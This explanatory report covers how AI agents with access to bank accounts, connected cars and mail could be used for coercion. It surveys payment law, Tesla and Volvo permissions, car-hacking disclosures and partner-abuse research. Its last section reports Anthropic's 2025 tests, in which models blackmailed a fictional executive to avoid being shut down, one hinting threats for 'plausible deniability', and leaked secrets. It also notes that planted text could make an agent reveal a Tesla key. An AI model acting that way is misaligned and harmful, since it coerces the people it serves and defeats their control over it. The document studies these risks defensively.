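Under the United Kingdom's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized only if the customer consented to it. The bank must refund an unauthorized payment promptly, and the customer usually bears no more than £35 of the loss. But the customer can bear the whole loss if they failed, deliberately or through gross negligence, to keep their login details safe. The EU's rules are similar, with a limit of €50. The bank has to prove gross negligence, and a record that the right password was used isn't necessarily enough to prove consent.

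A British user in the $800 case could therefore argue that they consented only to the electricity bill. The bank could answer that the user broke its terms by sharing the password. It is unclear how a court would weigh these arguments when an AI agent made the payment. UK banks must also refund many customers who are tricked into sending money to fraudsters, but those rules were written for cases where the fraudster tricks the customer, not the customer's software.

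The UK and the EU offer users a safer route, in which a licensed company can start payments from a customer's account with the customer's explicit consent. If a payment made this way turns out to be unauthorized, the bank refunds the customer and can then recover the money from the company if it was at fault. An agent whose maker held such a licence would fit existing law much better than one that types in the user's password.

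Signed mandates would provide better evidence in these disputes because they record what the user approved, but AP2 leaves the handling of disputes to others. The record could also count against the user. If a hijacked agent made a bad purchase within the user's limits, the purchase would appear to be one the user had agreed to in advance.

### What a spending limit leaves uncovered

These limits considerably weaken threats of direct loss. In the earlier example, a user faced a $200 demand and a 25% chance of losing $2,000 if they refused, so refusing cost $500 on average. If the agent can spend only $200, and the limit holds, refusing costs $50 on average, so the user should refuse. A refund rule has the same effect. If the user would bear only $50 of a $2,000 theft, the expected loss is $12.50, plus the trouble of claiming the money back. The unsettled law on agents therefore affects leverage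 as well as compensation, because a user who doesn't know whether the bank will refund them has more to fear.

Banks can also make it easier to escape a threat. According to Mills, some banks are planning how to quickly secure an account and restore the customer's access after an agent causes trouble.

A spending limit doesn't restrict what the agent can see, though. Transaction history can show payments to a clinic, a divorce lawyer or a betting site, and a regular transfer to someone the user's family doesn't know about. The read-only access that banks prefer prevents theft but still reveals all of this. A user who wants help with a budget could reveal less by connecting only the account used for household bills, or by sharing three months of records instead of ten years.

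A spending limit also doesn't cover payments that the agent fails to make. If an agent doesn't pay a $90 insurance premium, the policy may lapse, and an uninsured accident could cost the user far more than any spending limit. Missed rent can put a home at risk, and some lenders remotely disable a car when its buyer falls behind. A mandate permits the agent to pay but can't force it to. AP2's receipts record payments that succeeded or failed, so a payment that the agent never attempted produces no receipt.

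The user can avoid most of this danger by setting up automatic payments for essential bills directly with the bank and making sure the agent can't cancel them. Alerts about missed payments should also go to a phone or mailbox that the agent can't access.

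## What can an agent do with a connected car?

A spending limit doesn't protect property that an agent can operate directly, such as a car. A connected car has its own mobile data link. When the owner taps "lock" in the maker's app, the app sends the request to the maker's servers, which check that the account may control that car and pass the command to it. The car locks its doors and reports the result. An agent normally sends commands through the same servers, using an interface the maker offers to outside developers.

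Connected-car interfaces usually let software find the car, lock and unlock it, heat or cool the cabin and, in an electric car, manage charging. Some models also allow remote start.

### What outside software can tell a Tesla to do

Tesla's *Vehicle Commands* lists about 70 commands that outside software can send through Fleet API, the company's official interface. They include opening the trunk, venting the windows, sending a destination to the navigation system and switching on Sentry Mode, which records events around the car. The horn and headlight commands work only when the car is in park, and remote start works only if keyless driving is enabled.

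No command on the list steers, brakes or accelerates the car. The closest is one that caps its top speed, which parents can use when a teenager borrows the car. An app can also send the car a destination, but the driver can ignore it.

Those limits apply to the official interface, but a security flaw can expose more of the car's functions. In 2015, researchers remotely accessed a Jeep Cherokee's entertainment system and interfered with driving functions, according to Öz's *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (2026). No owner could have granted an app that kind of control, because the maker never offered it. After the hack, Fiat Chrysler announced a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles.

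An agent with ordinary permission therefore can't credibly threaten to crash the car, but it may be able to make the car less secure or harder to use. For example, Tesla's anti-theft feature, PIN to Drive, requires a four-digit code before anyone can drive. Tesla restricts the command that sets the code to owners and fleet managers. On recent software, an owner who can still log in to Tesla can also clear an unwanted code remotely. This is a good reason to keep the Tesla account, and the mailbox or phone number that recovers it, out of an agent's reach.

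The leverage this gives depends on the person. Suppose losing the car for two days would cost someone $300 in taxis and missed work. At the 25% chance used in earlier examples, the expected loss is $75, which is too little to make them pay $200. Someone who needs the car to reach regular hospital treatment stands to lose far more.

Permission for the car can also extend to the home. The list includes a command for HomeLink, which opens and closes garage doors.

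### Tesla's permissions

Tesla divides access into OAuth scopes, as Google does for Gmail. The table takes its scope descriptions from Tesla's *Authentication* and compares the scopes with what a simple task requires, charging the car overnight when electricity is cheap.

| Tesla permission | What it covers | Use for overnight charging |
|---|---|---|
| Profile information | Contact details, home address, profile picture | None |
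| Vehicle information | Live data, service history, ownership details | Might help, for example to check the battery |
| Vehicle location | Precise and approximate location | None |
| Vehicle commands | Unlocking, remote start, live camera, adding and removing drivers, scheduling software updates | None |
| Charging management | Charging history, bills and locations; starting, stopping and scheduling charging | Enough to set the schedule |

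Tesla's scopes let an agent manage charging without being able to unlock the doors. For this task, they come closer to least privilege than Gmail's scopes did for finding a flight confirmation.

The commands scope is much broader. A user who wants an agent to warm the cabin on cold mornings apparently has to grant the whole scope, including unlocking the car and adding drivers, because Tesla has no separate scope for climate. Smartcar, a company that connects apps to cars, describes Tesla's permissions as limited and offers finer ones of its own. These restrict the app, but Smartcar still needs Tesla's broad permission to carry out the commands.

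Apps with access to a Tesla's general vehicle information used to get its location too. Tesla introduced a separate location scope in November 2024, according to its *Announcements and Changelog*, and told developers that apps without it would lose access to location data. An agent without this scope can still see where the car has charged if it has the charging scope, and the owner's home address if it has the profile scope.

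Users can decline individual scopes, but Tesla's *Third-Party Tokens* describes a setting that lets a developer require users to accept every scope the app requests before continuing. Tesla requires developers to request only the scopes their app immediately needs, but as with Gmail, this hardly limits a general-purpose agent.

#### The virtual key

On most Teslas, an OAuth token isn't enough to operate the car. The app also needs a virtual key, which is a cryptographic key that the owner adds to the car's own list. The two checks happen in order:

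1. The app signs the command with its private key and sends it to Tesla with its access token.
2. Tesla's servers forward the command only if the token is valid.
3. The car checks the signature against the public keys on its list, and does nothing if none of them matches.

To add a key, the owner opens a link or scans a code from the app's developer and follows the prompts in Tesla's phone app. Tesla's *Virtual Keys for Third-Party Applications* explains that the key doesn't expand the app's OAuth permissions, so an app that has a key but only the charging scope still can't unlock the doors.

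This arrangement stops someone who steals only the token from operating the car. It gives much less protection against a hijacked agent, because the agent's software holds both the token and the private key, so it can sign commands correctly. Most business vehicles, and Model S and X cars made before 2021, don't require signed commands.

An agent that operates the owner's phone could get around both the scopes and the virtual key by opening Tesla's own app.

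### How an owner removes an agent

The fastest way to cut off the app is from the car's touchscreen. Removing the virtual key on the Locks page immediately stops the app from sending commands and receiving live data. The touchscreen also has an "Allow Mobile Access" switch, which turns off remote access to the car.

 

Tesla puts that switch in the Safety menu, so the owner can reach it from the driver's seat even if they have lost their phone.

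An owner who is away from the car can remove the app through their Tesla account instead. Tesla's *Managing Access With Third-Party Apps* warns that the change can take a couple of hours to sync, so an agent removed at noon might keep its access until about two o'clock. Resetting the Tesla password also helps, because an app must then get the owner's authorization again.

Waiting for the access to expire is less useful. A Tesla refresh token expires after three months and works only once, but each use produces a new one, so an agent can keep renewing its access.

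Since May 2025, Tesla's app has also shown owners how outside apps use their cars. Users of Muse lacked this kind of independent record. The commands scope covers adding drivers, so owners who remove an agent they no longer trust should also check the lists of drivers and keys.

So an owner who can reach the car or log in to the account can leave the agent fairly easily, which weakens any threat to interfere with the car.

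### Volvo's narrower permissions

Volvo offers outside developers fewer commands and divides them more finely. Its *Connected Vehicle API* has one scope for locking, another for unlocking and a third for starting and stopping the engine. An owner can therefore allow an agent to lock the car but not unlock it.

Unlocking can also require someone to be at the car. Volvo's documentation describes an unlock request that fails because nobody pressed the trunk handle in time. This requirement would stop an attacker in another country but not a thief standing beside the car. A privacy setting can also block remote commands, and a car that has stood unused for several days may not respond to them until someone starts it.

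Logins may also expire sooner. Volvo makes its users log in again every seven days, according to the documentation for evcc, an open-source program for charging electric cars. This is inconvenient, but it limits how long an agent the user has forgotten about keeps its access. Tesla's protection is stronger in another respect, because its cars check each app's signature themselves.

### Add-ons for OpenClaw and Claude

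Developers have published several add-ons that let an AI agent operate a Tesla. Maniar's *My Tesla* and Van Horn's *Tesla* are for OpenClaw, the open-source agent described earlier. ClawHub's *Tesla Skill* connects a car to Anthropic's Claude. The broadest, tescmd, works with both OpenClaw and Claude and, according to PyPI's *tescmd*, covers every function of Tesla's Fleet API.

| Add-on | Main commands | Where it stores credentials | Confirmation described |
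|---|---|---|---|
| My Tesla | Locks, climate, charging, trunk, windows, Sentry Mode, location | A file on the user's computer | A "--yes" in the command for unlocking and many other actions |
| Tesla | Locks, climate, charging, location, horn, lights | A file on the user's computer | None |
| Tesla Skill | Locks, climate, charging, horn, lights, vehicle data | Tokens and private key in a folder on the user's computer | None |
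| tescmd | All of these, plus remote start, PINs, speed limits and driver management | The operating system's credential store, by default | A prompt before waking a sleeping car |

The confirmations are weaker than they look. The agent writes My Tesla's commands itself, so it can add "--yes" without asking anyone. Requiring the flag may prevent a careless mistake, but it wouldn't stop a hijacked agent. The prompt in tescmd is there to save money, because Tesla charges developers for waking a car. OpenClaw's own settings can require the owner's approval before it runs a command, which is a better check because the model can't answer for the owner.

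Tesla Skill tells the model never to share the private key, even if the user asks for it. Planted text might still cause the model to share it. It would be safer to keep the key where the agent can't read it and have a separate program do the signing.

An agent can also learn much more from a car than its current position. With tescmd, a Tesla can send more than 120 kinds of data to the user's computer as it drives, and the agent can receive an alert when the car enters a chosen area or exceeds a chosen speed. An agent could use such an alert to open the garage as its user arrives home. Over a few months, the same data would show where the user sleeps, works and spends their evenings.

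A listing shows that an add-on is available, but not that people use it or that every command works. Van Horn's had about 2,000 downloads but only two current installations, and three ever. The My Tesla and Van Horn add-ons both rely on an unofficial interface through the TeslaPy software library. PyPI's *TeslaPy* warns that this interface will stop working as cars begin to require signed commands, except on pre-2021 Model S and X cars. The two add-ons may therefore already be unable to unlock many newer Teslas.

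Carmakers' built-in assistants have been more limited. When Tesla put xAI's Grok in its cars in July 2025, it couldn't issue commands to the car. An update that December let it set navigation destinations. Older voice controls in many cars can change the temperature, usually for someone sitting inside. Newer assistants may do more, and owners would then need a way to limit them, because a built-in assistant may not need an OAuth grant or a virtual key that the owner can remove.

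### Flaws in the makers' own systems

Someone who wants to control a car may not need to hijack an agent, because the maker's servers can already send commands to every connected car. More than a third of the software vulnerabilities in connected cars come from outside apps, websites and cloud services, according to research described in McRae's *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (2026). Researchers have found several serious examples since 2024.

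Until mid-August 2024, an attacker could remotely control functions of millions of Kia vehicles using only a vehicle's licence plate, according to Dark Reading's *Millions of Kia Vehicles Open to Remote Hacks via License Plate*. Sam Curry and other independent researchers reported the flaw to Kia and published their findings on 26 September, after the company had fixed it.

That November, Curry and Shubham Shah found a flaw in Starlink, Subaru's connected-car service. Curry's *Hacking Subaru* says the flaw gave access to all the service's vehicles and customer accounts in the United States, Canada and Japan. An attacker could have started, stopped, locked, unlocked and located a car, and retrieved a year of its location history, accurate to within five metres. Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours of hearing about it, according to ThaiCERT's *A vulnerability in Subaru Starlink allows remote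 hacking of vehicles* (2025), and the findings became public in January 2025.

Dealers' systems can expose cars too. In August 2025 Eaton Zveare, a security researcher, described flaws in an unnamed carmaker's dealer website, which more than 1,000 US dealerships used. Using a friend's car, with permission, he showed that an outsider could track it, unlock it and start its engine. SecurityWeek's *Flaws in Major Automaker's Dealership Systems Allowed Car Hacking, Personal Data Theft* reports that he believed the attack would have worked on any of the carmaker's models since 2012 with a standard data connection. Related systems exposed customers' personal information and financial documents. Zveare reported the flaws on 3 February 2025 and the company fixed them within a week, according to CyberInsider's *Web portal flaws allowed hackers to remotely unlock cars across the U.S.*

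Shah and Curry published another case in November 2026. Shah's *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world* (2026) describes accessing customers' accounts and remotely controlling an unnamed maker's connected cars. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* reports that the flaws affected two makers, could have let an attacker open the doors and start the engines, and are now patched. Shah dates the research to July, but Tom's Hardware dates it to early 2026.

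These were demonstrations by researchers, not crimes, but they show that an owner's settings can do little about a fault in the maker's systems. Owners who had never connected an agent were as exposed as those who had. Signed commands help if a server passes on a command from someone whose key isn't on the car's list, but they help less if the maker's systems accept an intruder as the owner.

A flaw in a device inside the car can take much longer to fix than a flaw on a server, where one fix protects every customer at once. UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* describes a flaw in an anti-theft device that dealers installed in at least 2.2 million cars. From about five yards away, an attacker could unlock the doors or prevent a parked car from starting. Malwarebytes' *Millions of cars could be tracked and unlocked* (2026) reports that the researchers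 told the device's maker, Acrisure, in January 2025 and that Acrisure released a fix about 18 months later, on 20 July 2026.

Each owner has to install that fix through an app, and many don't know they have the device. It stays active even if the buyer declined to pay for it. The researchers recommend making someone press a button inside the car before a new phone can connect to such a device. Like Volvo's trunk handle, this would keep out an attacker who has only a remote connection.

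### Do car security rules cover an owner's agent?

The main international rule, UN Regulation 155, took effect in 2021 and requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from the servers that communicate with it. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. The United States doesn't apply UN vehicle regulations, and its road safety regulator's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary.

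The regulation puts duties on carmakers, but it doesn't limit how much control an owner may give an app or require an agent to ask before it unlocks a door. If a hijacked agent sends a valid, signed command, the carmaker's systems may have worked as intended. The regulation's list of threats does include owners tricked into enabling an attack, so approval authorities could reasonably ask carmakers to consider hijacked agents.

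The EU's Data Act gives people the right to obtain data from the products they use and share it with others, but it doesn't require carmakers to accept commands from outside software. Volvo Cars runs a portal where owners can share vehicle data by entering the recipient's email address. This makes it easier to switch repair shops or insurers, but it could also help an agent's company collect years of driving data.

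SB 1394, a 2024 California law, deals more directly with unwanted access. Legislators wrote it for people whose abusive partners track them through a car. It requires carmakers to provide a way to switch off remote location access from inside the car, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Carmakers have also set up an online process for ending another person's access, and must act on a completed request within two business days, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents them. In June 2026 the group supported SB 719, a bill that would give carmakers more time to build the in-car controls.

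The online process is a poor fit for a hijacked agent, because it covers another person's access, while the agent uses access the owner granted. Two business days would also be a long wait for someone facing a threat. A switch inside the car would work faster and wouldn't require the owner to prove who was misusing the connection.

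## How have people used shared access to coerce one another?

California's legislators wrote their car law because some people were already using connected cars against their partners. Couples often share passwords, phone plans and apps, and an abusive partner can use that access to make threats without hacking anything. Lenders have also installed devices that stop a car from starting when the borrower pays late. In both cases, someone got access with permission and then used it as leverage.

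### Partners who already have the password

In *A Stalker's Paradise*, Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018) studied technology in abusive relationships in New York City. They held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors, all women, and interviewed 50 professionals who worked with survivors, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. They identified 27 kinds of attack, most of which required no technical skill.

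The typical abuser was what the researchers call a UI-bound (user interface-bound) adversary, someone who logs in with the right password and then uses only the menus and buttons that any user would see. The researchers heard 47 reports of abusers tracking phones through ordinary services such as Find My Phone. They heard of only three cases of confirmed spyware on a device, though 15 participants suspected it.

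Abusers often had access before the relationship deteriorated. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the victim's phone, and 28 described victims who had shared passwords as a sign of trust. Other abusers guessed passwords or the answers to security questions, which is easier for someone who knows the victim well. Some threatened violence or eviction to get the password.

Abusers used all three forms of leverage described earlier:

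- **Private information.** A case worker described threats to reveal on Facebook that a partner was HIV positive unless they obeyed. Abusers also threatened to publish intimate images if the victim reported the abuse or left.
- **Acting as the victim.** One abuser contacted a woman's potential employers, pretending to be her, and sabotaged her meetings with them.
- **Lockout.** Abusers changed passwords and turned on a second login step. One victim couldn't recover her Facebook account because the codes went to a phone number that the abuser held.

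In the clearest example of coercion, a case worker described a woman whose partner pays for her phone and threatens to cancel it unless she obeys him. Her sick grandmother knows only that number, and the woman can't afford another phone. The partner would lose almost nothing by cancelling the contract, but the threat is powerful because she depends on the number.

These counts don't show how common each kind of abuse is. The survivors were all clients of centres that help victims, most had already left their partners, and many of the reports came from professionals describing other people's cases.

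Later research has found similar methods. Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020), in *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, examined five online forums where people discussed how to monitor a partner. They concluded that this surveillance is hard to address because the attacker has both physical access and the target's trust. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) presents a system to help vulnerable people communicate privately, and assumes that the abuser may be able to open the victim's phone. It also cites a survey that found more than 2,000 different devices on sale that could be used to spy on a partner.

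#### Why changing the password can be dangerous

Locking an abuser out of an account at once can be wrong for someone who lives with them, though it is normally the right response to a stranger. Freed and colleagues warn that removing spyware may provoke worse violence, because the abuser notices that it has stopped working. An attorney told them about a client who tolerated harassment because she thought reporting it would put her in more danger.

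Professionals often advise survivors to get a phone that the abuser doesn't own, but many survivors can't afford one. At least seven survivors said the abuser got into any new accounts they opened. Nine said their abusers had found and deleted evidence of the abuse, including a journal that one woman kept on her phone.

The right precautions therefore depend on the victim's situation. *Stories from survivors* (Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues, 2017) divides survivors' use of technology into three phases: physical control, escape and life apart. Cutting off the abuser's access is probably safest in the last phase, while someone still living with the abuser may need to leave the old accounts running and make plans on a device the abuser doesn't know about. Freed and colleagues suggest tools that would let a victim keep sending the abuser harmless data instead of suddenly sending none.

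*When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) and *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) examine the help people can find online or get from language models.

The US Safe Connections Act of 2022 made it easier for survivors to leave a shared phone plan. A survivor can ask the phone company to separate their line, and the company must normally do so within two business days. The woman with the sick grandmother could now keep her number, but she would have to pay for the line herself.

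### Smart homes and car apps

Abusers can use connected devices to control a victim's home. In 2018, women told *The New York Times* about an air conditioner that switched itself off and a front-door lock whose code changed every day. But abusers seem to use these devices more to monitor people than to control their homes. According to *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers*, research on smart-device abuse found a heavy focus on audio and video surveillance.

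An Australian woman's former boyfriend stalked her for months and was allegedly able to control her Land Rover's windows and stop the car through phone apps, according to KUOW's *Domestic abusers are weaponizing apps and in home devices*. KUOW also cites a survey of organizations that help victims, in which half reported that offenders used phone apps for stalking and 41% reported GPS tracking. The survey figures don't show what share of victims experienced either.

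An abuser may still have access after the relationship ends. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that abusers were using connected homes and cars to frighten victims who had already escaped. California responded with SB 1394, the 2024 law mentioned earlier.

#### What SB 1394 now requires

Carmakers said they couldn't meet the original law's deadlines for changes to the cars. On 30 June 2026, the day before the first of these deadlines, the governor signed SB 719, which postponed them.

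| Carmaker's duty | Deadline in the 2024 law | Position since 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offer an online process for ending another person's access, and act within two business days | July 2025 | In force |
| Let the driver switch off remote location access from inside an existing car | July 2026, if a software update can add the switch | July 2027 for model year 2027 and older, unless technologically infeasible |
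| Provide the same switch in new cars | January 2028 | As soon as practicable after sale for model years 2028–2030, unless infeasible; all cars from model year 2031 |
| Show people in the car what is happening | January 2028, when someone outside has used the car's remote services or seen its location | From model year 2031, whether location access is switched on |

A person using the online process must supply the vehicle's identification number and proof that they legally possess the vehicle, such as the title or a court order. A court order giving one person sole use of the car takes priority over a title in both names. The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 719* (2026) reproduces, forbids the carmaker from charging a fee or requiring the account holder's approval. Once the carmaker has ended someone's access, it must not give that person any newer data about the car.

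Using the switch inside the car must not alert the account holder. That should help, although an abuser who checks the car's location every day would still notice when it stopped updating.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued that a new model takes seven to eight years to develop and that some older cars can't get the switch through a software update. It warned that car sales in California might have to stop if the deadline stayed. Davis Vanguard (2026) reported that the head of the Consumer Federation of California called the delay "despicable" and said it would put women at risk.

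Carmakers probably needed more time for some models, but the delay affects the part of the law that would help most in an emergency. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) worried that two business days was too long for someone who needed the car to escape. The same committee's *SB 719 (Cabaldon)* (2026) repeats that leaving is the most dangerous time in a violent relationship, but the committee accepted the delay because the online process would remain.

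SB 719 also narrowed the law. The law now covers only vehicles with a gross weight rating of 6,000 pounds or less, which excludes many large pickups and SUVs. It also defines a connected service as a mobile app provided by the carmaker or on its behalf. The law may therefore not cover an AI agent that sends commands through an outside developer's software, even if an abusive partner set up the agent.

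### Lenders who can stop a car

A starter-interrupt device lets a lender prevent a car from starting. Some US lenders require one for subprime loans, which go to people with poor credit records. In *Auto Controllers*, Weil traces the devices to the late 1990s, when borrowers typed in a new code after each payment. Later versions added GPS and a wireless connection, so a lender could track a car and disable it from a phone.

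KCUR's *Your Car Won't Start. Did You Make The Loan Payment?* (2014) cites a *New York Times* figure of about 2 million vehicles with starter-interrupt devices, which let lenders remotely prevent a car from starting. Electronic Design's *Technology comes for the repo man* quotes the *Times*'s estimate that lenders used the devices in about a quarter of subprime car loans. Both figures are too old to show how common the devices are today.

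The devices can be very effective. Weil quotes a dealer who said, "It's amazing how people manage to pay when they know their car won't start." They work partly because software carries out the threat, so the borrower has little reason to think the lender is bluffing. A US court later accepted $500 as a reasonable estimate of the harm from one wrongful shutdown. At that figure, it makes sense to pay nearly $500 to avoid an almost certain shutdown, but only $125 if the chance is 25%, as in earlier examples.

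Whether this is coercion depends on the baseline. The borrower owes the money and agreed to the device, so stopping the car after a missed payment looks more like enforcing a contract than blackmail. But many borrowers had little choice about the terms. One told CBS News that she took out her loan because she would die if she couldn't get to dialysis.

#### What borrowers reported

T. Candice Smith told Nevada legislators that her car shut off on a Las Vegas freeway in 2012. Her lender denied responsibility and said the device could only stop a parked car from starting. According to Weil, the lender disabled the car at least four more times, although Smith was never more than a couple of days late on a payment. Atta Krah (2023) describes a lender that disabled a mother's car when she was taking her asthmatic daughter to an emergency room.

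Auto Dealer Today, a trade magazine, replied that nobody had verified a case of a lender using a device to stop a moving car. Weil suggests that a disabled starter may explain Smith's experience, because it would prevent a driver from restarting an old car that had stalled for some other reason. A faulty or badly installed device could also be to blame. The dispute matters for safety, but disabling a parked car can also be dangerous if someone needs it to get to hospital.

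#### Wrongful shutdowns

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that some companies activated the devices in the cars of borrowers who weren't behind on their payments. The bureau attributed this to errors in the companies' internal systems (*Supervisory Highlights, Issue 28, Fall 2022*, 2022). Some cars wouldn't start, and others beeped a late-payment warning each time the borrower started them, often for several days. The bureau thought the beeps could also harm people, because a borrower might stop using the car for fear of a shutdown.

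The bureau sued one company, USASF Servicing, in 2023. USASF's policy was to sound warnings for four days after a missed payment and disable the car on the fifth. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Opinion and Order* (2024), the company wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times from 2016 onwards and sent more than 71,000 wrongful warnings. The causes were programming errors, communication failures between systems and human mistakes.

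At least 1,500 of the shutdowns came after the company had explicitly promised the borrower not to disable the car. Borrowers have less reason to comply if they may be punished anyway, which is Schelling's point about assurances.

USASF went bankrupt and never answered the lawsuit, so the court didn't test these facts at trial, but the company had admitted the figures to the bureau. In its final *Order* (2024), the court estimated the harm at about $3.8 million from wrongful shutdowns and about $21.3 million from wrongful warnings. It also imposed a $10 million penalty for these and other violations. Because the company was bankrupt, the judgment didn't guarantee borrowers the full amount.

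Pew Charitable Trusts' *Late payment a kill switch can strand you and your car* (2018) lists laws in Nevada, New Jersey and New York that limit lenders' use of kill switches in cars. Nevada's 2017 law, which Weil considers one of the strongest, makes lenders wait until a payment is 30 days late before disabling a car and provide a way to restart it in an emergency. The emergency restart is a particularly good safeguard because it protects the borrower even when the lender has made a mistake. Weil objects that such rules don't address the larger problem, which is that lenders can use the devices to squeeze payments from people who can't afford their loans.

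### How well does the comparison with AI agents hold?

The researchers, legislators and regulators in these cases were looking at people and companies, so applying their findings to AI agents is an inference. The table compares the three cases.

| | Abusive partner | Lender with a starter-interrupt device | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Trust, ownership or force | Loan contract | Permissions the user granted |
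| Reason to make threats | Control over the victim | Payment | Access alone doesn't provide one, though a hijacker or the agent's company might have one |
| What the other person may depend on | Phone, home, money | Car | Accounts, records and the agent's work |
| Power that remains once access ends | Violence, stalking, publishing copied material | Repossession, legal action | Mainly whatever someone can do with copied data |
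| Reach | Usually a few people, in the time the abuser has | Thousands of cars | Many accounts per user, at any hour |

A secure login gives little protection against a party that is supposed to be logged in, whether that is the UI-bound adversary or an agent. The useful protections are limits on what an authorized party can do and records that it can't delete. A user who keeps the only evidence of a dispute in a mailbox that the agent manages could lose it as easily as the woman who kept a journal on her phone lost hers.

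Dependence matters as much for agents as it did for the phone and the car. A user could lose an agent that books restaurants without much trouble, but might hesitate to cut off one that handles their insurance claims and can find all the paperwork. Keeping a separate copy of important records and a second way to do urgent tasks would reduce that hesitation, much as Nevada's emergency restart does for borrowers.

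The wrongful shutdowns happened without bad intent. USASF gave its software the power to disable cars, and ordinary bugs then disabled thousands of them. A company that runs an AI agent could make a similar mistake with far more customers at once.

These cases show what someone with a motive could do with shared access. Abusers want to control their partners and lenders want to be repaid, but the cases don't show that an AI model would want anything from its user.

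The dangers of leaving an abuser are also very different from those of cutting off an agent. Survivors may have to hide their plans because the abuser can follow them, hurt them or use their children to stay in contact. An agent can't do these things itself, so a user who distrusts one should normally revoke its access at once. The main exception is when a person is behind the threat and already has copies of the user's private information.

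An agent has some advantages over a human abuser. It may have access to a person's mail, payments and car at the same time, and it could search ten years of messages much faster than a jealous partner could. It also wouldn't have to stop monitoring to sleep or go to work. These differences would make monitoring easier, but they wouldn't replace the fear of violence that keeps many victims from leaving.

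The closest parallel may be an abuser who uses the victim's agent. A partner who knows the agent's password could use every account connected to it, and the agent would have no obvious way to tell the partner from the user. Agent companies could reduce this risk by giving each member of a household a separate account and showing users every device that is signed in. Freed and colleagues recommend that designers review new features from an abuser's point of view before release, and an agent connected to so many of a person's accounts would be a good candidate.

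## Have AI agents coerced anyone?

AI agents have often coerced people in simulations. Access alone gives an agent no reason to threaten anyone, so researchers have built fictional situations that supply one and recorded what language models do with the leverage they find. Real incidents are fewer and harder to interpret. Muse gave out a seller's address and an OpenClaw agent deleted an inbox, but both were errors and involved no threats. In a hostile case from February 2026, the agent targeted a stranger, not its user.

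### The 2025 blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 language models from several developers, including itself, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each model played Alex, an agent that oversaw email at a fictional company, Summit Bridge. Alex could read all the company's mail and send messages without anyone's approval.

In the main version, Alex's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. Alex then learned from the mail that an executive called Kyle Johnson planned to shut it down that afternoon and replace it with a system that had a more global outlook. It also learned that Johnson was having an affair he wanted to hide from his wife. Nobody asked Alex to threaten him. In the role of Alex, Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs.

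In an earlier run of a similar scenario, Claude warned the executive, Kyle, that his wife and the board would receive details of his affair if he went ahead with the wipe. It then wrote, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." The threat combines a demand with a consequence for refusing, which are the main parts of Nozick's account of coercion. It also promises confidentiality if Kyle complies, the assurance that Schelling thought a threat needs. Since Kyle was fictional, the tests couldn't show whether a real person would have given in.

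Other threats were less direct. In a demonstration, an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.6, operated a simulated desktop and had seven minutes left before the shutdown. It listed five options, including doing nothing and asking Kyle to talk, which it judged unlikely to work. It then wrote a message that hinted at the affair without mentioning it, and wrote in its reasoning that this preserved "plausible deniability". A user who received such a message might understand the threat but struggle to prove that it was one.

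In some hostile responses, the model revealed Kyle's affair instead of threatening to. In one run, Sonnet 3.6 told his wife in an email disguised as an automatic company alert. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told every employee. Once the Secret was out, Kyle had nothing to gain by complying, so the models had lost their leverage. They were trying to stop him directly, which is closer to what Schelling called brute force.

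#### What triggered the blackmail

Anthropic varied two pressures on the models: the planned replacement and the conflict between Alex's goal and the company's new direction. The table shows how often eight of the 16 models used blackmail.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
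| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% | 0% |

The last column shows the control condition, in which the models still had sensitive personal information about Kyle but faced no replacement and no conflict. None of the 16 models blackmailed him. Knowing a secret wasn't enough to produce a threat in these tests, which is reassuring for users of personal agents because an agent that reads years of someone's mail will almost certainly come across something embarrassing.

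The results in the middle column are less reassuring. In that version, the company told Alex that its replacement had the same priorities and performed better. Some models reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others didn't believe the description of the new system, or simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of faulty reasoning, distrust of the set-up and some inclination towards self-preservation.

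A user who decides to stop using an agent is in much the same position as Kyle. A threat is weaker when the user can easily leave, but in these tests a decision to get rid of the agent prompted many of the threats.

Anthropic also tested whether models would leak secrets when nothing threatened them. Alex had access to confidential defence blueprints, and its own company had guaranteed not to shut it down. Someone claiming to represent a rival company that shared Alex's goal then asked for the blueprints. Every model sent them at least occasionally, with rates from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three others. None had specific evidence that the request was genuine, and Anthropic compared the leaks to people falling for scams.

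The goal in the instructions strongly affected how often Opus 4 leaked. Anthropic tested eight goals in the leak scenario, each of which conflicted with the plans of the company in the scenario. The model leaked in 84% of runs when its goal was individual autonomy, but in only 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. Anthropic therefore advised caution about telling a model to pursue a particular goal strongly.

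#### Telling the model not to do it

Anthropic then added three plain rules to Opus 4's instructions. One forbade it to spread people's personal affairs "or use them as leverage". Blackmail fell from 96% of runs to 37%, and leaks of company secrets fell from 96% to 75%. The rules helped, but the model still often resorted to blackmail despite a direct ban, so a similar rule in a user's agent settings wouldn't guarantee that the agent never blackmails them.

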